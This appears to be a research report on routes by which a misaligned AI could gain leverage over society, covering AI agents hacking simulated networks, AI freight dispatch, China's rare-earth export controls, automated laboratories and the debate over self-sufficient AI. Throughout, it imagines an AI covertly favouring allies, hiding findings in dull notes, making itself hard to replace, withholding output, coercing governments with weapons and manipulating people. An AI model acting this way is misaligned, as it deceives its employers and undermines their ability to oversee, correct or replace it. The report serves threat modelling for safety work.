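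AI agents have become much better at gaining access to computer systems within a single year. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

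The institute then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The simulated network follows many recommended security practices. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models nevertheless broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

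| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The head of the institute wrote that his staff had expected the test to last much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages the models had: the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might or might not notice an intruder within 15 hours. Outside simulations, agents have already spread from one company's computers to another's.

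Even a complete success in Zero Energy would be evidence only about access to a company's network, and how much more an attacker must do to halt operations varies between industries. Maersk's terminals depended on ordinary office computers, so losing them halted the cargo. In Ukraine, the power companies restored supply while their control computers were still infected, because people could work the switches by hand. Freight may therefore be easier for an AI to stop than electricity, but customers can also reroute it more easily.

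Large utilities can afford to check their own networks with the same models, and Lee and Conway consider some of them already among the best-protected organisations anywhere. They worry more about small electricity co-operatives, water companies and pipelines, many of which lack basic security and share technicians even for routine computer support.

### Authority that operators hand over

An AI wouldn't have to break in if the operators put it in charge. Electricity operators have so far been cautious. Automatic equipment has balanced supply and demand for decades, but it follows fixed rules. In 2025 California's grid operator began testing a language model that reads reports of equipment outages and summarises them for engineers, who still make the decisions. Software has more freedom at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, decides when large batteries charge and sell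 power, within limits their owners set.

Freight companies have gone further. C.H. Robinson, an American firm that matches cargo with lorries, announced in 2025 that its AI agents had completed more than three million tasks, such as quoting prices and processing orders. In May of that year, Aurora Innovation began running lorries between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in that seat at the lorry manufacturer's request. Some operators have probably delegated more to AI since then.

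Seized access is becoming less scarce, since a $168 run of a commercial model can now do what once took a team of specialists. The ability to keep a service stopped for weeks is still rare, and it matters most where people have no substitute, which is more true of electricity than of shipping. Authority over dispatch is scarce because a company will usually let only one AI system do the job at a time, even though many could.

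Seized access is also hard to keep, because using it reveals it. Authority that operators delegate to an AI can last for years in full view. They can withdraw it at any time, as Aurora did, but may become reluctant to once they have dismissed their human dispatchers. The time they would need to resume the work by hand then limits the AI's leverage, just as recovery time does after an attack. A company can keep that time short by practising running without its AI.

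An intruder in an infrastructure system and an AI that runs one differ most in what they can offer others. An intruder can offer little except to stop the harm it is doing, and its victims have a strong reason to break any deal they make with it. Even a supplier who withholds a scarce product has something its customers want. An AI that dispatches freight can do favours, such as sending profitable loads to hauliers who have helped it, or delaying a competitor's parts by a day and blaming traffic. It could also have heavy goods delivered, which would be hard for an AI that had only stolen money.

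Each favour would have to look like ordinary business, because the company sees the invoices and its customers complain about late deliveries. An AI dispatcher that favoured its allies too often would look incompetent, and its employer might replace it without ever suspecting that it had other goals. The safest favours for the AI would be those that cost its employer almost nothing, such as choosing between two hauliers who charge the same price, which a large freight company does thousands of times a day.

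## Controlling a scarce product: China's rare-earth export limits

Factories make things that other people want, so an AI with a foothold in industry should have more to bargain with than the ability to stop a service. The strongest recent example is China's hold on rare earths, a group of 17 metals that go into magnets, lasers and many other products. China began limiting exports of seven of them in April 2025, and by November the United States had lifted or suspended several of its own measures against China. An AI running a plant would be in a much weaker position than a state with an army, so this case is roughly an upper limit on what an AI could gain by controlling production.

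### What rare earths are for

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but they seldom occur in rich deposits, and they are so alike chemically that separating them is difficult. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supplies. The best magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. Electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles depend on these magnets, and even petrol cars have them in their seats and windscreen wipers.

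To make rare-earth magnets, miners concentrate the ore, refiners separate it into individual oxides, and other firms turn the oxides into metals, alloys and then magnets. In 2024 China accounted for 60% of the world's mining of the rare earths used in magnets, 91% of the refining and 94% of the production of sintered magnets, the main high-performance kind. In 2005 it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets.

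### Two rounds of export controls

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which required exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for certain magnets that contain them. Exporters could still sell abroad with a licence, but the licences came slowly. Shepardson's *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments* reports that magnet exports halved in April and that applications sometimes needed hundreds of pages of documents.

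Carmakers ran short within weeks. Just Auto reports that Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift on 26 May and planned to restart on 6 June. Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago was idle for a week in May, though Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that Ford had moved up a week of planned downtime, so it may have lost little output. *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is ‘day to day’* (Naughton and Miller, 2025) reports that in June Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, still called the supply "hand-to-mouth" and said MOFCOM was approving the company's applications one at a time.

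The United States responded by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet engines and ethane, a raw material for plastics. KVIA reports that after talks in London in June, it agreed to lift those restrictions while China approved rare-earth exports. The American concession was smaller than it looks. A person familiar with the American discussions told CGTN (2025) that the government had "escalated to de-escalate", imposing new restrictions so that it could trade them away. Tom's Hardware nevertheless calls the deal a symbolic victory for China, because the United States normally treats export controls as a security matter and keeps them out of trade talks.

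On 9 October China added five more elements to the list and, in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), claimed authority over goods that foreigners make abroad. A Korean firm selling a motor part to Germany would need a Chinese permit if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the part's value. MOFCOM would in principle refuse all military users. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. That estimate is an upper bound, since China would presumably have licensed much of the civilian trade.

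Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea three weeks later. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October rules, buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year and restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. It also suspended for a year its new port charges on Chinese shipping and a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on its lists.

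All three American concessions undid measures that the Trump administration had introduced in 2025. China therefore mostly gained protection from new pressure, which is easier to win than a change in another country's settled policy. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

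The truce is also short. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027. The United States has extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, although the White House had described the deal as the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026) reports that China exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026 while still holding back supplies to the United States.

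China has treated Japan more harshly. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japan's armed forces, and she refused China's demand for a retraction. In January 2026 China tightened controls on goods with possible military uses bound for Japan. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). China was still restricting supplies in July, which suggests it had not got what it wanted. In Baldwin's terms, the same resource had a narrower scope than its success with the United States implied. It could help China win relief from tariffs, but a public retreat over Taiwan would have done Takaichi far more harm than a shortage of magnets.

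### Why buyers could not go elsewhere

Other suppliers have tried this and failed. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, but Europe bought liquefied gas from elsewhere, used less gas and filled its storage sites. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to about 15% in 2023, and European governments kept arming Ukraine.

Buyers of rare-earth magnets had none of those options at the scale they needed. Engineers can design motors with less dysprosium or none, but carmakers cannot redesign and test a model in a few weeks. Stocks were also small, and in June 2025 some German companies said theirs would last only until the end of the month (Fortune, 2025). Low cost may explain the small stocks. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026),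 so purchasing managers had little reason to worry about them, even though carmakers could not finish a car without them.

A rare-earth refinery takes far longer to build than the ten days Maersk needed to rebuild its computer network. Few firms outside China make the specialised equipment, and delivery can take several years. Refiners also need data on how the elements behave during separation, and magnet makers need practical experience of meeting customers' specifications. China sought to keep that knowledge in the country. MOFCOM's *The Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 62 of 2025* (2025), part of the October package, barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving foreign rare-earth plants substantial help without permission. It also covered the skills needed to assemble and repair production lines.

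China could also restore supply to one customer at a time, and so reward or punish each government separately. The NotPetya attackers had no such option, because they could not unlock the machines they had disabled. In October 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry told European governments that China was ready to keep easing licences for them and hoped for help with Chinese firms' licence applications in return. Most buyers therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with China, even while they looked for another supplier.

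### The incentive to replace a supplier

A country has reason to pay for an alternative supply if

$$qH > C,$$

where $q$ is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, $H$ is the loss it would cause, and $C$ is the yearly cost of the alternative. The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest about $60 billion over ten years to meet their own demand, or $6 billion a year. If a complete cut-off lasted a month and cost a twelfth of $6.5 trillion, about $540 billion, the investment would be worthwhile once the yearly chance exceeded about 1.1%. Higher running costs outside China would raise that figure, and so would a smaller loss. Before 2025 a sensible buyer might still have put the chance below it. By using its leverage, China raised everyone's estimate of $q$.

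An individual company may still decline to pay more for magnets made outside China. If it does pay and no cut-off comes, it loses sales to a competitor that bought from China. Investors in a new refinery face a similar risk, because Chinese producers can expand output and push prices below what the refinery needs to stay open.

Governments have stepped in for that reason. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a critical-minerals reserve worth about $12 billion. Worldwide, governments' financial commitments to all critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. Stockpiles are the cheapest protection. The IEA estimates the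 net operating cost of holding a year's worth of the most exposed rare-earth imports for every country outside China at about $200 million.

China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Some of the decline so far must come from plants that investors approved before China imposed the controls. Progress is also uneven across the supply chain.

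| Stage | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing sites there could meet, with planned expansions | Yearly output outside China by 2035 if announced projects also succeed (rare-earth content) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | About 25% | Under 40,000 tonnes |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | Well below 20% (magnets) | About 18,000 tonnes |

Under these plans, much of the new ore would still have to go to China to be made into magnets. Buyers can also hurt themselves if they stop buying from China too quickly. The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026) reports that more than 28,000 components in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain four minerals whose supply China dominates.

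Japan's experience after 2010 gives some idea of how long the effort will last. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, and Japan released the captain on 24 September. China denied that there was an embargo, and Japan had other reasons to end the dispute, so it is uncertain how much any halt in shipments influenced the release.

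Japan then spent years reducing its dependence on China. It lent money to Lynas, an Australian company that refines its ore in Malaysia, and helped manufacturers use less rare-earth material. Japan's total demand for rare earths fell to 30% below the 2010 level, the IEA reports, and China's share of its imports dropped from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

Elsewhere, efforts to replace Chinese supply faded as the fear subsided. Prices soared in 2011 and then collapsed, and Molycorp, the company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. China came to make almost all the world's sintered magnets. Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to replace the supplier, but they may give up if the supplier behaves well for a few years and keeps its prices low. Replacement is more likely this time because governments have guaranteed prices and China has renewed its threat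 every few months, but China will probably keep much of its leverage into the 2030s.

### What an AI in charge of a plant would lack

An AI that managed a rare-earth refinery would control the same kind of product as China but would lack China's means of keeping that control. No foreign government could send police into a refinery in Inner Mongolia, and Chinese courts can punish an engineer who takes a job helping a competitor abroad. A refinery's manager depends on other people for this protection, and they can withdraw it.

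A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, illustrates how little power a manager's position gives against governments and courts. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, days after the Dutch government had issued an order allowing it to block the company's decisions. China halted exports from Nexperia's main Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, a concession China obtained because the plant was on its territory. The court's ruling stood, however, and the chief executive remained suspended.

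Removing an AI manager would be simpler still, because the owner would not need a court. If the AI refused to ship more magnets until somebody met its demands, the owner could switch it off and put people or another model in charge. Customers might wait days for their magnets, rather than the years it takes to build a new refinery.

Ownership would be more secure, since police and courts protect it, and an owner can often refuse to sell without giving a reason. But an AI would have to own a factory through a compliant person or the untested kind of company that Bayern proposed, and a government that discovered the arrangement could stop enforcing that ownership and seize the plant.

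An AI manager that cannot openly refuse to sell could still quietly favour some customers, as an AI freight dispatcher could. This would matter most during a shortage, when a place near the front of the queue can determine whether a customer's factory stays open. It would matter little in normal times, when the customer could buy elsewhere.

### When only the AI understands the plant

Dismissing the AI would be harder if nobody else could run the plant. Separating rare earths can take hundreds of tanks in sequence, and small changes in one affect the purity of what comes out of the others. Suppose an AI has been adjusting such a refinery for ten years, its settings work better than anyone else's, and the engineers who used to run the refinery have retired. The owner could still switch the AI off, but the plant might then produce nothing its customers would accept.

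Companies have sold know-how before without treating the sale as a danger. General Motors was one of two companies that invented neodymium magnets in the early 1980s. In 1995 it sold its magnet business to a group of investors that included Chinese firms, and the investors later moved production to China. The United States is now paying to rebuild its magnet industry.

Even so, the AI's leverage over the plant's owner would probably be weaker than China's over foreign buyers. The owner would already have the building, machinery and permits, which take much of the time in a new project to put in place. It would also have years of sensor records, which new engineers or another AI could study to learn how the first AI ran the plant. The plant might restart within weeks, with a less pure product, and improve over several months. The AI could make this harder by keeping poor records or making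 the process needlessly complicated, but an owner who compared the plant with others might notice the extra cost.

The comparison would be less useful if the same AI also ran the other plants. A developer could supply one model to most of the world's refineries, and each owner might believe it had alternatives because dozens of firms competed. If the model became untrustworthy, all the owners would need engineers at once, and few would be left to hire. The scarce asset would then be the model's skill, and its concentration could exceed China's 91% share of refining even if no firm had a large market share. The developer could still withdraw the model from every plant, but doing so would halt much of the world's production.

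Know-how is also easier to take elsewhere than a refinery. A government trying to reduce its dependence on China would give a lot for it, perhaps money, computing power or protection. But if an AI taught a customer everything, its know-how would no longer be scarce there. China can punish its engineers for teaching others, but the AI could not punish the customer for doing so. It would do better to run the new refinery itself and explain as little as possible. A customer that remembered China's export limits of April 2025 would have good reason to insist on an explanation before paying for the plant.

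## Directing experiments: AI in automated laboratories

Know-how such as a refinery's settings comes from years of trial and error, and an AI that directed a laboratory could produce more of it. In 2026 several research groups let AI systems choose experiments that robots carried out. Like the shop trials, these projects mainly show what an AI can do and how much help it needs.

### How GPT-5 made a protein cheaper

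The best-documented trial is by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without growing living cells. Researchers use this method to make and test proteins quickly, but the ingredients are expensive.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react and measured how much of a glowing test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

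In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates (plastic trays with 384 tiny wells) containing 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team reported in 2025, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Those prices cover only ingredients. The experiments used roughly three litres of mixture, which would have cost about $5,000 at the earlier team's $1,676 a litre. GPT-5's first mixtures were probably more expensive, and the machines and wages presumably cost far more. Forty-six of the paper's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo.

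Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 noted that identical samples were giving very different results, the staff reformulated several ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. GPT-5 also proposed so many extra ingredients that the staff asked it to rank them, and they then bought many of them. The record came from small tubes that people filled by hand. The same mixture made less than a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates.

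It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Halfway through, the staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, which together accounted for most of the cost. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the earlier record. The results then improved sharply, but the staff did not test these changes separately. The recipe is also less general than readers might assume from the headline figure, since one of the best mixtures made easily visible amounts of only six of twelve other proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the laboratory still needed experienced operators for practical details.

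Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a required quantity to make room for other ingredients, and the software failed to catch it. In the other, a coding mistake left every well with only two sugars. Both flaws were harmless, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in a laboratory, unlike most false sentences, can damage equipment or create a hazard.

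### Whether people now do less

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer systems do more of the planning. In chemistry, a University of Toronto team is trying to get AI to set up the laboratory too. A scientist would state what to study, and the AI would identify the available equipment and plan the robots' movements. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) reports that the AI built a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, and completed a real chemical experiment.

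Google has also connected an AI agent to a robot that handles liquids. In one search for molecules that bind to a particular protein, the agent identified one as better, but a comparison with control samples showed that it was not. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that researchers still review the agent's designs, check its plans and supervise the robot.

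AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into experiments. Its AI agents plan the work and coordinate the instruments, but people built and restocked the laboratory, prepared the materials, dealt with a few breakdowns and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). Other laboratories run around the clock because graduate students repair the robots remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

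People now do a smaller share of the planning than in the Ginkgo project, where they wrote every instruction to the robots. They still do most of the supplying and repairing, so an AI could not run any of these laboratories for long without them.

### How a remote laboratory handles an order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. Few are available to rent for now, so an AI with money would find it harder to rent one than to rent a computer. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* counts only a handful of commercial ones. A 2025 RAND study found 15 organisations with cloud labs worldwide, but most of these labs seem to serve only their owners. One provider's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

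Customers also have to specify each experiment in the laboratory's own software, usually with help from its staff. The operator can refuse or stop the work at several points.

| Stage | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer explains its aims and agrees terms | Turn the customer away |
| Order | The customer specifies an experiment, and staff check that the machines can run it | Ask questions or reject it |
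| Stock | Staff buy and prepare materials | Decline to supply them |
| Run | Staff load the machines, and robots do the experiment | Halt the machines |
| Results | The laboratory sends data or samples | Withhold them |

These opportunities are useful only if someone is checking for misuse. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, find that many new biotechnology firms know little about their export control obligations. They warn that limited screening might not stop a determined customer that could hide its identity and intentions.

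An AI acting alone would need a person or company to sign the contract with the laboratory. A misaligned AI could get access more easily if it were already working for a customer, as GPT-5 was, because the customer would have opened the account and answered the laboratory's questions.

### The rules on screening

The rules are stricter for buying synthetic DNA than for ordering experiments. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, report suspicious orders and keep records for at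 least eight years. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding, but the policy does not bind privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them. Signatories of GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* range from the heads of the leading AI companies to AI sceptics. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency responsible would get enough funding (王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

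Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

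Cloud laboratories fit awkwardly into these rules. According to the Center for Health Security, the 2024 American framework, which the new policy replaced, covered them when they distributed synthetic DNA. But screening DNA is different from judging an experiment's purpose, and *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that cloud laboratories do both.

### From a discovery to something people use

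A laboratory can copy its findings at almost no cost, whereas a factory has to replace the goods it sells. A single finding may be worth more than all the laboratory's equipment. But most findings have no practical effect until somebody manufactures a product from them, tests it and gets permission to sell it.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went through these stages almost as fast as any new medicine ever has. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government researchers finalised the vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the United States authorised emergency use on 18 December.

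| Stage | Moderna's vaccine | A typical new medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory work and animal tests | About nine weeks | Three to six years |
| Human trials | About eight and a half months | Six to seven years |
| Approval | 18 days (emergency use) | About a year |

Moderna could design the vaccine in two days because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. It also had billions of dollars in government support and 30,000 volunteers for the main trial, and it began large-scale production before the trial results were in. Even so, the company took until late March 2021 to ship 100 million doses to the American government.

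AI would shorten this path less than its speed at designing experiments suggests. If the stage it speeds up takes a share $f$ of the total time, even making that stage instantaneous would speed up the whole path by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, including four and a half before human trials. Removing that early stage would make development 1.6 times as fast, but it would still take seven and a half years. Removing Moderna's two days of design would have saved less than 1% of the time.

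An AI might save more by choosing better medicines to test, since about nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. It would still have to wait for test results. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost at once, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative.

Some findings can be used much sooner. Another laboratory could try the Ginkgo recipe as soon as it had the ingredients, with no medical trial. New materials fall in between. Carmakers would want a magnet that worked as well without dysprosium, but they could not use it at once. An AI that wanted to benefit from its discoveries quickly would do best with tools and methods for other researchers, although these bring less public influence than a medicine that millions need.

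### Destroying and directing

The most serious worry about laboratories is that a weapon would not need to go through these stages, because unlike a medicine, it doesn't have to be safe or have anyone's consent. A misaligned AI that obtained such a weapon might do enormous harm without another conversion step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that enforcement of the main safeguards, controls on DNA orders and exports, is not keeping up with falling technical barriers.

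An automated laboratory does little on its own, which is somewhat reassuring. Brockmann and colleagues expect that in most cases such a laboratory would help with only certain steps of a weapons programme. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people overstate the present danger, partly because operators ask customers about their goals. It still favours building safeguards now because automation will improve. That seems right, especially since the laboratories of late 2026 already leave less of the planning to people than Ginkgo's did.

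The power to destroy is different from the power to direct, or get people to do particular things. In 1990 the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and 24 of his followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people in a poison-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Police raided its buildings two days later and arrested its leader within two months. The cult had less influence over Japan after the attack than before it.

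An AI could in principle make a government obey by threatening to use such a weapon, since the government might concede a lot to avoid the harm. The government would first have to believe that the AI had the weapon. As with a threatened blackout, it would then doubt whether giving in would end the danger and whether an AI that still needed people would really attack them. The second doubt would not apply to an AI that could survive without people.

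An attack could kill millions of people and leave the AI with no influence over the survivors. The AI's power would count as contained in this report's comparison of footholds, but the attack would still be a catastrophe. Laboratories therefore need protection even if they turn out to be a poor route to wider power.

### What an AI could keep

Skill at designing experiments is not scarce, because many laboratories can use the same models. Commercial cloud laboratories are scarcer, but an AI with money could hire a contract research company, where people do the experiments. A new finding is scarce until others have it too, which may be soon if competitors are running similar models on similar problems.

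People can easily revoke an AI's access to a laboratory, since the operator can close the account and the AI's employer can replace the model. What the AI has learned is harder to recover than money, because nobody can make every copy of an AI forget a recipe it has saved elsewhere. But the laboratory also keeps the results, so the AI would have a monopoly on that knowledge only if it hid what the results meant, which it could do by writing dull notes about its best findings. Ginkgo's project produced almost 150,000 measurements, far more than its staff could check by eye, but they could have asked a different model to look for anything the notes had missed.

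Selling a finding is difficult too. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents partly solve this for human inventors, but an AI would need a person or company to own the patent. The AI could instead send a buyer a sample without the recipe, if it had someone to make and mail it.

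An AI could gain more influence by staying in its role and steering the research. Ginkgo's staff bought ingredients because GPT-5 recommended them. A research director who trusted an AI's recommendations might buy from a particular supplier or drop one medicine in favour of another. Many promising ideas in science fail, so a biased choice would be even harder to spot than a freight dispatcher's favours. But an AI that made too many biased choices would eventually have fewer discoveries than its rivals.

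## Running an industry without people: the debate over self-sufficient AI

An automated laboratory stops when nobody restocks it or repairs its robots, and so do the power stations and chip plants that keep an AI running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggested in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that forecasters should watch for the time when these facilities could run without people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died.

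Cotra proposed this milestone because people were arguing over whether the latest models already counted as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot of room for dispute. It is much clearer that no AI today could keep a power station running without people after a plague.

### What an AI would have to run

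Just to survive, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their chips, the buildings around them and the power supply. With today's technology, that would take swarms of robots. To multiply, Cotra explains, they might first make their software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same chips. Then they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build data centres and power stations for the chips. They would also need a way to make the robots and the etching machines. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials as old ones ran out and survive hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

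The milestone depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what it can do. If an AI could run power stations but people still ran them, it might not be able to take over in time. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable.

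Cotra links the milestone to human extinction because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. That should deter an AI that wants to go on existing and understands its own position, but not one that overestimates its robots or has a goal it can achieve without surviving. She also warns that an AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work, or might manipulate and coerce people into making it self-sufficient. She therefore argues against waiting for the milestone before adopting safety measures.

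### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036 and possible by early 2031. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They debated the question in the magazine Asterisk (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

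Lee's pessimism comes from years of writing about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots are still a rare sight. Lee blames some mixture of engineering problems, maintenance and thin profits. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

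Cotra expects the next ten years to be different because AI will become much more capable. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI systems will soon do AI research better than people and that the systems they produce will learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data. If she is right, Lee's examples are a poor guide, because the developers of delivery robots had no such systems to help them. Such systems would still face physical delays, such as waiting for spare parts, however quickly they learned to make repairs.

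### Enough robots, but not yet good enough

Humanoid robots are the most obvious replacement for human workers because they can use tools and buildings designed for people. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts the total by the end of September at over 38,000. Counts for the first half vary considerably. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, whereas the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 for China alone (廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

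The projected number of robots doesn't by itself rule out Cotra's date. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, and IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 79% a year. If that rate continued, manufacturers would have shipped a total of ten million by the end of 2034.

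It is much less certain whether those robots could do the work. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, which together came to about 4,000 robots.

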